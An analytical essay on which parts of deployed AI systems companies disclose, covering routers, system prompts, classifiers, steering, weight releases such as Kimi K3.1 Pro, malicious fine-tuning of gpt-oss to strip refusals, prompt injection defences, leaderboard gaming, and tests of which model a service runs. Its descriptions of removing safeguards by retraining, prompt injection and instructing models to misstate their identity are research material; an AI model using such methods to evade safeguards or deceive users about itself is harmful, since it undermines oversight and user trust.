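# Which parts of a deployed AI system should be disclosed, and to whom

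## The parts of a deployed AI system and the people who might be told about them

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using billions of numbers that its developer tuned during training. People rarely use such a model on its own. ChatGPT, Claude and the help bot on an airline's website are deployed AI systems, which consist of one or more models plus the software, filters and written instructions that a company adds. Much of the debate about AI transparency concerns how companies make the models, especially what text they train them on and how much computing power they use. Deployment facts concern how a company runs the system for its users, such as which model answered, what instructions came before the user's question, and whether a filter was triggered.

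Companies disclose some facts about their deployed AI systems to everyone, some to a few people under confidentiality, and some to no one. Whether these choices are sensible depends on the fact and on who is asking.

### One request, from the screen to the answer

Suppose a woman types a question about the security of her home network into a chat app. Seven aspects of the deployment can affect the reply she reads: live experiments, routing, the system prompt, classifiers, model identity, weights and steering. Their order varies between companies, and some systems may lack some of them.

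Before any software reads her question, the company may have put her in a test group. In a live experiment, or A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of a system and compares the results, so two people using the same app at the same time may be using different models. Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in early A/B tests on live traffic, the rate of flattery was 69% lower among free users and 75% lower among paying users with the new main model than with the old one.

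Her question then reaches a router, software that chooses which model will handle it. GPT-5's router chose based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools such as web search, and explicit cues like "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on live signals, including when users switched models by hand. Once someone hit a usage limit, a smaller "mini" model handled the remaining questions. Fortune (2025) reported after the launch that many users had assumed GPT-5 was one model trained from scratch.

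The software places a system prompt, a set of instructions from the company operating the system, before the user's question and sends both to the chosen model. OpenAI trains its models to rank system instructions above those of an outside developer, and the developer's above the user's. A company can change a system prompt quickly, so it is useful for fixing problems. Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in June 2026, handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors did. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) that it had largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its own chat site, and that it would work on the training of later models. A business that uses the same model in its own app, with its own system prompt, does not automatically get that fix.

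Next, a classifier may check the question. A classifier is a separate model that labels requests or answers and can trigger a block, a human review or a fallback, which passes the request to a different and usually weaker model. Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a rival model on Fable 5's answers. The system sends requests flagged for cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifiers flag so many requests that Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. If the woman's question about her network looks enough like a question about breaking into one, Opus 4.8 will answer it.

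If the request triggers no safeguards, it reaches the model she thinks she is using. The model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run and alter it. Model identity means the exact model and version behind a product name or an answer. A product name doesn't reliably identify the model. In ChatGPT, the name GPT-5 covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a mini version of each. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by contrast, are two names for one set of weights. Anthropic gives Mythos, which has some safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners.

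The company can still change the model's behaviour while it is answering, which is called a steering intervention. The first version of the Fable 5 system card, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), lists three ways to do this: altering the prompt, adding a steering vector, or swapping in a small set of retrained weights. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity towards or away from some behaviour.

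Finally, a classifier may check the answer and block it. If the answer isn't blocked, it appears on the screen, perhaps with a model name above it and perhaps with a notice that the system switched models.

### Who would use the information

The woman with the network question has about a minute to decide whether to rely on the answer, ask again or go elsewhere. To decide, she needs to know what happened to her request, and a long technical document is little use to her.

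A downstream developer is a company that builds its own product on another company's model. It decides whether to use the model, which version to use and what to retest after a change. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between the providers who make a general-purpose model available and the deployers who put it into an application. It assigns each group its own disclosure duties because deployers are closer to the people affected.

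Independent researchers have to decide what they have measured. If a router sends half of a test's questions to a mini model, the score does not describe any one model's performance. Auditors, hired by a company or appointed by law, decide whether the company's account of itself is true. Regulators decide whether the company has broken a rule, and sometimes whether the rule itself is sound. The public includes people who never open the app, such as a job applicant whose CV a model has ranked. Members of the public decide what to object to and what to ask of their representatives, often without knowing that an AI system was involved.

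Telling all of these people everything would not work. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the research, concludes that too little disclosure leaves people unsatisfied, while too much can overload them and even lower their trust. Raman and colleagues add that disclosure may prevent no harm if the reader lacks the context to understand it or has no means of redress.

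The idea of giving different readers different information about AI systems developed over several years. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short standard description of a model's uses, performance and limits. Meta introduced the system card in 2022, arguing that a description of one model does not explain how a product made of several will behave. On 27 March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on AI accountability. In a chapter of that report, *AI System Disclosures* (2024), the agency wrote that how a company discloses something will depend on the intended audience. It wanted some information to go to everyone, perhaps on a label like the one on food packaging, and sensitive information to go only to trusted groups, including government.

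The organisations that commented to NTIA had different readers in mind. The US Chamber of Commerce wanted documents that an average person could follow. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was thinking of regulators opening an investigation. Credo AI, which sells tools for managing AI risk, proposed disclosures for downstream developers and the relevant government body, and explicitly excluded the public. A group of Berkeley researchers complained that long model cards and system cards did not serve users or affected people.

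NTIA also found that Google had published a model card for PaLM 2, the model inside its chatbot Bard, but not for Bard itself. People could therefore read about the model's intended uses and known limitations, but had no comparable information about the service they were using. This gap matters more now than it did then. The agency proposed describing each system at several levels of detail for different readers, and the European Union has since used a version of this approach in its documentation form for AI models.

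### Four forms of disclosure

Another chapter, NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), divides disclosure into push, in which companies release documents, and pull, in which outsiders get information through access to the system. A finer division is more useful for facts about deployment.

A standing notice is a general statement that a mechanism exists, with an explanation of its purpose, and can stay on a help page for years. An event notice is a message telling a user that a mechanism has acted on a particular request; a "route receipt" naming the model that handled a message would be one. Content disclosure means publishing the mechanism itself, such as the text of a system prompt. Under restricted access, named outsiders such as auditors or regulators inspect the mechanism and keep what they learn confidential.

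A company can use one of these forms and refuse another for the same mechanism, as OpenAI does with its defences against prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that the model will follow them when it processes the text for a user. The GPT-5 system card gives standing notice that OpenAI has several layers of defence. It also describes the content of one layer in some detail. After the model has drawn on a connected service such as the user's email, its browser can open only stored copies of web pages, so that no live request can carry the user's data out. OpenAI mentions further defences but does not describe them all, "due to the adversarial nature of prompt injections".

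That split is reasonable if the stored-pages defence works even against an attacker who knows about it and the other defences depend on secrecy. An ordinary reader can't find out whether they do, but an auditor with restricted access could.

A developer can also give a standing notice without an event notice. Fortune (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came out, users whose requests touched on cybersecurity or biology saw a notification that they had been moved to a less powerful model, while users who asked for help with cutting-edge AI development got a deliberately weakened answer and no notification. Anthropic had described those hidden limits in its public system card, so a user who read the card could know that the limits existed but not whether they had weakened a particular answer. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised it to describe a fallback to an Opus model instead.

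### What companies publish now

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest count of what AI companies disclose. "Foundation model" is their term for a large general-purpose model. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

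The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for lowest at 14. The average in 2024 was 58, but the fall is hard to interpret because the team had made the test harder. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. The drop in cooperation is clearer, with 30% of the companies the team approached agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before, according to the team's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

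Companies appear to do better on deployment than on training. On average, they earned 9.2 of the 34 points for how the model was made (27%), 13.8 of the 30 for the model and its release (46%), and 17.8 of the 36 for its distribution and use (49%). Much of the last score comes from documents that firms publish anyway. All 13 companies state which uses they permit and prohibit, but their average score on usage data was 25%.

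The picture gets patchier when one takes the seven deployment facts singly and looks for the indicators that come nearest to each.

| Deployment fact | Nearest questions in the index | Result for the 13 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Does the company release them? Does it describe its protections against theft? | 5 release them; 8 describe protections |
| Model identity | Is there a change log? Is there a protocol for versions and retirement? | All 13 have a change log; at least 6 disclose no version protocol |
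| System prompt | Has the company disclosed the default prompt for at least one channel? | At least 3 have (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM) |
| Classifiers | How does the company enforce its usage policy, and how often? | Average of 69% across all five usage-policy questions |
| Routing | None by name | No score |
| Steering | None by name | No score |
| Live experiments | None by name; a question on release stages comes closest | 7 describe release stages |

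Timing explains the blanks, since the team finalized its indicators between January and April 2025 and GPT-5's router arrived that August. But the index also leans towards public disclosure, and none of its indicators covers whether a company tells a user that a filter or a fallback has just acted on a request.

Companies have stopped publishing some facts about deployment that they once disclosed. In 2024 Amazon promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan text models and give them time to switch. For its newer Nova models, it told Wan and colleagues that it does not publicly disclose its versioning protocols. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card described how human reviewers and classifiers enforced its rules, with warnings, suspensions and bans for repeat offenders. The team found much less about enforcement in the card for o3, the later OpenAI model they scored.

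Publishing a model's weights does not disclose the rest of the deployed system. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) distinguishes openness, the public release of weights, from transparency, the release of significant information about a company's practices. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release weights, but they scored 32 and 26 for transparency. Someone who downloads an open model can study it in full without learning anything about the prompt, router or filters that its maker uses on its own chat site.

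### The case for secrecy, and four questions to put to it

Companies have real reasons to withhold some information about their systems. People who know exactly what a filter detects can write prompts that evade it. Details of how a company guards its model's weights might help someone steal them. Rivals can copy a clever design. Records of how a system behaved may contain users' private conversations, and contracts with suppliers or customers can forbid disclosure.

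Companies often give these reasons more vaguely than they need to. Anthropic gave the index team the same sentence about proprietary information and competitive advantage for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google was more specific, arguing, for instance, that outsiders could combine figures for computing power and model size to reverse-engineer its approach. But of the five kinds of justification that Wan and colleagues list for Google, four concern training data, computing power and architecture, environmental impact, or cost. Only one, the difficulty of measuring distribution and downstream effects, concerns what happens after release. The theft argument has also turned out weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic and Google both cite security when they decline other questions, yet both describe their protections for weights in enough detail to earn the index's point for that indicator.

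A general appeal to security or trade secrets therefore does little to settle what should be disclosed, and to whom. Four questions are more useful, and their answers differ between facts about a deployment.

1. Who can act on the fact? A notice that a weaker model has taken over is worth a lot to the person waiting for the answer. The numbers in a steering vector would mean nothing to her, though a researcher might learn a good deal from them.
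2. What does secrecy protect? A filter that fails once attackers understand it has a better claim than a system prompt that would merely embarrass its author.
3. Can the company undo the disclosure? It can replace a published system prompt the same afternoon. It cannot call back weights that thousands of people have downloaded.
4. Can anyone outside check the claim? A user who reads "answered by model X" has only the company's word for it, and in that case an auditor's access to the servers may be worth more than another notice.

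## Weights: Moonshot's public release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, launched a language model called Kimi K3.1 Pro. At first people could use it only through Moonshot's apps and its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. On 4 November the company put the weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, where anyone can download them. The model consists of 2.8 trillion numbers, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

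K3.1 Pro is therefore an open-weight model, while Claude and ChatGPT run on closed models, whose makers do not release the weights. It is also a strong model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to make the model worse at hacking before publishing its weights. The model's skill at exploiting software flaws had risen steadily during training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material scattered through the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed the security material and exercises but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

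### How much the removal achieved

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, built on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the published version solved 81%. Kimi K3, its predecessor from July, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

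The score rose by 57 points between K3 and the unfiltered model, and removing the data lowered it by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain. Most of the gain probably came from the general coding practice that Moonshot wanted to keep, since a model that can find and fix a fault in a large program already has many of the skills needed to exploit one.

OpenAI saw something similar in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with the company's closed o4-mini. The two had similar general abilities and did about equally well on biology tests, although gpt-oss had seen about half as much biology text in its early training. Halving the data is a mild cut, and removing more might have a larger effect.

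The 81% also describes the model as released. Someone with enough computing power and a collection of security exercises could try to train the missing skill back in, and the 90.5% version gives a rough idea of what they might get. Removing data before release can make a model somewhat safer, but this case suggests that it can't remove a dangerous skill that overlaps heavily with a useful one.

Outsiders can now test the published model, but they can't repeat Moonshot's comparison, because the company did not publish the unfiltered version and used its own test.

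### What people can do with a copy

Someone who uses a model through a chat window or an API sends text and gets text back, while someone with the weights can also examine the computation in between. As the model processes a question, each layer produces long lists of numbers, and the model computes its answer from them. A researcher with the weights can record those numbers, change some of them and see how the answer changes. Much of the research on why models produce particular answers depends on being able to do this.

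Weights also let researchers repeat an experiment exactly. A downloaded file stays the same, so another laboratory with the same software and settings can check the result years later. Outsiders can't do this with a hosted model once the company alters or retires it, which it can do at any time.

Open weights also give users privacy. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. A criminal gets the same privacy, because the developer can't see what people do with a model they run themselves.

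Finally, whoever has the weights can remove the safeguards. The download doesn't include the classifiers that a company runs on its servers, and further training can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss a short extra round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

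Someone who downloads a model's weights can study what the model does but may not be able to find out what it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

### Why publication is final

Even if Moonshot deleted its Hugging Face page, other people would still have their copies of the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) explains that once the files are widespread, the developer has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than it would with a hosted service.

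The developer also gives up the ability to make quick repairs, as Anthropic did when it changed a system prompt to fix Claude Fable 5's answers about suicide. If Moonshot finds a comparable fault in K3.1 Pro, it can publish a better version, but it can't make people switch, and those who like the fault will keep the old version.

The risk from a published model can also grow after its release. As people write better scaffolding (the software that splits a long job into steps and lets a model use tools), the same weights can accomplish more. A company can delay releasing weights but cannot reverse the release, which is a reason to set a higher standard of evidence for it than for disclosing any other part of a deployed system.

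### OpenAI's search for the worst case

OpenAI had tried to meet such a standard before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of open models usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. That rate is weak evidence of a model's safety when anyone can retrain it, so Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss themselves. They called the method malicious fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model.

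OpenAI's researchers used the company's own training tools to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in two fields. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

- **Biology.** They removed the refusals, trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, and gave it specialist datasets. Because the model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, they planted errors in published procedures and trained it to spot them.
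- **Cybersecurity.** They trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The model had a terminal and a web browser, with sites that gave away the solutions blocked.

The team compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", its label for capabilities that would significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes.

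In OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and lost on the others. It was generally the most capable open model, but on most of the tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the version OpenAI planned to release. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and gpt-oss stayed below o3. None of the models completed an attack on the simulated networks without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model had not reached High capability in either field.

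The study probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over rival open models, because the team did not retrain those models. It may also have understated what a patient attacker could get out of gpt-oss, because its training sets were small and its scaffolding simple. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, though it did bring in SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, for four more tests. On average, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on those tests, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

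I would still call this the right kind of test, because it examines what an attacker would have and not what the developer ships.

 

The cybersecurity result was soon out of date. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, without any malicious retraining. The network had no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to attack. Even so, a reassuring worst-case study from one year is poor evidence about the next year's models.

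### The marginal-risk argument

OpenAI based its decision to release gpt-oss partly on marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If a comparable model is already free to download, withholding another one keeps it from researchers and businesses but barely hinders an attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little once the weights are public.

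Moonshot reasons similarly. According to Maier, the company wants to avoid releasing a model that is better at hacking than every existing one, and it argues that closed models that have been on the market for at least three months still outperform K3.1 Pro. But closed models are a lenient standard, because their makers can filter requests and ban accounts, so a criminal can't simply use everything the models can do. AISI and CAISI switched off those safeguards to measure the full ability of the closed American models. Kimi K3's safeguards, by contrast, did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations during the tests.

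Other open models make a fairer comparison. DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. Removing hacking data lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, leaving the published version just behind V4.1-Flash, while the unfiltered version would have set a new record for open models. The published version is still a very capable tool for an attacker.

The main weakness of this argument is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of companies can each add a little risk and together add a lot. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Maier similarly complains that K3.1 Pro's 81% on real exploits is high for a model anyone can download, whatever its rivals score. A sensible rule would use both measures and set a ceiling that no release may exceed, even if a competitor's already has.

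Moonshot's best reply is that open models help defenders by letting more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that nobody has looked at for years. Many of those organisations could get the same help from a hosted model, but some can't send their code to an outside company, and a downloadable model is very valuable to them.

Defenders also benefit from any delay before attackers get an open model as good as the best closed ones, but only if they use the time to find and fix flaws in their systems. Barry puts the gap in hacking skills at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. AISI nonetheless called the misuse risk from open models "persistent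 and irreversible".

### The commercial case on both sides

The gap is smaller on general ability. For each open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a public closed model first reaching its score on a common index and the release of the open model's weights. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its release. By 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models, K3.1 Pro's score was 93 days old. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. The true gaps may be larger, since laboratories can reach a score privately before they release anything.

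A lead of two or three months is worth a lot of money to a company that sells access to the best model, and publishing the weights would end that lead at once. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes the fear that models will become a commodity if open ones stay close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, and that this would be disastrous for the leading laboratories' profit margins. The risk of these losses is a much stronger commercial reason for secrecy than most of the reasons companies give for withholding facts about deployment.

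Keeping weights secret doesn't stop all copying, however. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, Moonshot got some of the value of Anthropic's weights without having the weights themselves.

Companies that publish their models' weights can still earn money. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, points out that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and API access. Few customers have the hardware to run such a large model, so many will pay someone to run it for them. But other hosting companies can now compete with Moonshot for those customers.

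Governments have so far let companies decide whether to release weights. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The federal purchasing rule for AI does not require vendors to hand over weights.

### Access without publication

A company can give outsiders some of the benefits of weights while keeping the files.

With a fine-tuning interface, a downstream developer uploads examples, and the company trains a copy of the model on them and hosts it. The developer gets a model suited to its own work, and the company can screen the examples, keep its classifiers running and close the account of anyone who misuses the copy. Screening can miss harmful examples that an attacker has disguised as harmless, but the company can shut down a bad copy when it finds one.

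Supervised access to a model's internal activity would suit researchers who study how models work. The company would run the model on agreed inputs and let the researcher record the activity, or change it and observe the effect. This would take engineering effort, and the company would have to limit how much data it releases, since a large amount could help a rival. The researcher would also depend on the company's goodwill, which is awkward if the findings are unflattering.

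On-site inspection goes further by letting named outsiders work on the company's own machines, under confidentiality, and leave with results but no files. They could repeat OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning on a closed model, or check that the model on the servers is the one the company tested. The government tests of American models with their safeguards off were partial versions of this, as were SecureBio's tests of the retrained gpt-oss, a version whose weights OpenAI never released.

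A company that intends to publish a model's weights can offer the model as a hosted service first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. Eleven days is very little time to test a model that nobody can withdraw once the weights are public. A few months would allow people who don't work for the developer to do a proper worst-case study.

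### Who needs the weights

The woman who asked about her home network has no use for the weights. Even at four bits each, K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. She needs to know which model answered her. She may benefit indirectly from the release if open models bring down prices or let a small company build something she likes.

Most downstream developers can also manage with an API if they get a fixed version and reasonable notice of changes. The exceptions are those whose data must stay on their own machines and those who can't risk a supplier switching the model off.

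Researchers' needs vary more. Someone measuring how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice needs a stable version and permission to send many questions. Someone studying how language models represent facts or plans needs to examine a model's internals, and an open model such as K3.1 Pro is often enough. But a researcher checking whether a particular closed model has a hidden flaw needs supervised access to that model, because studying another model's weights would not show whether the flaw exists.

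Auditors and regulators need to be able to run severe tests on the deployed system, and researchers are still working out how much access those tests require. Auditors and regulators can run them on the company's premises, so they rarely need their own copy of the weights.

People who never use the model have the least use for its weights, but they share the risk of releasing them. The useful disclosure for them is a worst-case study, published before the weights, with scores for the model both as released and after hostile retraining. Moonshot's figures for its model with and without the hacking data are part of such a study, and other developers could publish the same comparison.

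## Model identity: the version of Llama 4 that topped a public ranking

People who download a model's weights may not know which model earned the scores in the announcement. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick. In its launch text, which Willison quoted, Meta reported that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick scored 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking of chatbots. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher. This experimental version was not the model Meta released.

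LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, shows each visitor answers from two unnamed models, and the visitor votes for the better one. The site then scores the models so that the gap between two scores predicts how people will vote. If one model leads another by d points, it should win about 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests. A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead should win just under 52%.

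The difference was partly visible in the model's label on the site, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and users soon began asking about it. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 contest results. In a statement recorded by Willison (2025), it said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model "to optimize for human preference". It also promised to rank the released version and update its policies.

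Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions and was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls this reply somewhat evasive but notes that LMArena did not forbid customised models. The label was accurate, but Meta left out the fact that the score did not apply to the model people could download.

The released version did much worse. Neowin reported that it ranked below rivals that were already months old. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all beat it. Neowin also reported that a Meta executive denied manipulating the results. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places the released model 15th of the 101 models it tracked at the time on a separate index that combines many tests. The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the length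 and formatting of answers, so presentation explains some of its success.

### Why the best of many scores is too high

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that LMArena had a wider problem. Companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. The researchers assembled records of 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. In a sample of about 5,800 contests from January to March 2025, they counted 27 unreleased models being tested by Meta and ten by Google. Including the site's separate vision ranking, Meta had 43. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same ranking.

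A small example shows why this inflates scores. Suppose a company enters identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200, and each measured score is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low. A single copy scores 1200 on average. With two copies, both score low only a quarter of the time, so the better score is 1210 three-quarters of the time and 1190 otherwise, for an average of 1205. With five copies, the best score averages 1209.4, even though the model is no better.

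Real errors look more like a bell curve, so the inflation keeps growing slowly as the company adds copies. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among ten identical copies will average about 15 points too high, and the highest among 27 about 20.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them in the ranking. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose which score to publish can still benefit by publishing the higher one.

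The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in their simulation but only about 50 from testing twenty, and these figures are hard to reconcile. LMArena objects that they chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes come in.

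On a bell curve, the best of 50 draws averages about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is plausible for voting noise. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points. Noise alone is unlikely to produce that, so voters would have to like some variants much more than others. A company that picks a variant people really do prefer hasn't made a statistical error, and new votes won't remove its lead. LMArena considers this a good use of the site, and it is, as long as the company releases the variant it picked.

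LMArena's stated policy was to publish scores only for models that companies release publicly, so the Llama 4 episode was a failure of that policy. Willison complained that citing the policy did not answer the concern about companies picking the best of dozens of scores. LMArena later said it would mark a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. This should deal with most of the noise. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to go further by permanently publishing every score and setting a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time.

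### Composer 2 and the model underneath it

A product's name can also hide another company's model. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 as its own new model. A developer who intercepted the tool's requests found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model that Moonshot had released in January, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning. VentureBeat reported that Cursor confirmed the connection within hours and quickly blocked this way of intercepting requests.

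Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5 and trained it further. Its co-founder Aman Sanger called not mentioning this at launch "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot backed Cursor's account and said Cursor had used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

A reader in the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quoted an unusual condition in Kimi K2.5's licence. A commercial product that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" in its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The newsletter Natural 20 put Cursor's revenue at a reported $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month.

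Given those figures, the standard licence would require the name in the product itself, not just in a blog post. The partnership may have had different terms, though, and Moonshot did not publicly accuse Cursor of a breach. In May, Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, said the attribution question was still unresolved. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 in its launch announcement for Composer 2.5 that month, so it could evidently disclose its supplier and still sell the product.

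The base model matters to a business deciding whether to let Composer read its code. If the business knows the name, it can look up tests of Kimi K2.5, check its own rules about Chinese suppliers, and investigate if someone later finds a flaw in the base model. Cursor's extra training may have changed how the model behaves, so those test results would be only a guide.

### Why asking the model proves little

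Asking a model to identify itself is an unreliable way to learn exactly which model it is. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models about their identity, 500 times each. The models usually gave only a family name and a developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When the researchers asked about size or numerical precision, fewer than 5% of the answers were right.

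What a model calls itself depends on its training and instructions, and an operator can change the instructions. When Cai and colleagues added a system prompt telling Google's, Mistral's and Alibaba's models that they were Meta's LLaMA, the models often identified themselves as LLaMA. Whether a model says it is an AI also depends on its instructions. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) found in *Disclosure by Design* that hostile instructions could almost entirely suppress that disclosure.

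A model's statements about its identity are still somewhat useful when nobody has tried to disguise the model. Singh and colleagues collected such statements from scraped LMArena contests. They can help show that a model comes from Meta, but not whether it is the same Maverick that Meta later released.

### Comparing the pattern of answers

A better test is to ask a service the same question many times and compare its answers with those from a trusted copy of the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model's answers vary, but how often it gives each answer differs from one model to another. An auditor can use that difference to check which model the service is running.

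Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a formal test. They asked for continuations of 25 snippets of Wikipedia, usually ten times each, and measured the similarity of two continuations by counting the positions at which both had the same piece of text. They then calculated

D = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service),

where S is the average similarity between answers to the same prompt. If both sets come from the same model, answers are as similar across the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. To find out whether D is too large to be chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate it. If the real D is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled values, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

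The test detected a typical alteration in about 77 of 100 attempts (a median power of 77.4%). The alterations included watermarks and quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision to make the model cheaper to run. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's copy of one small Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did.

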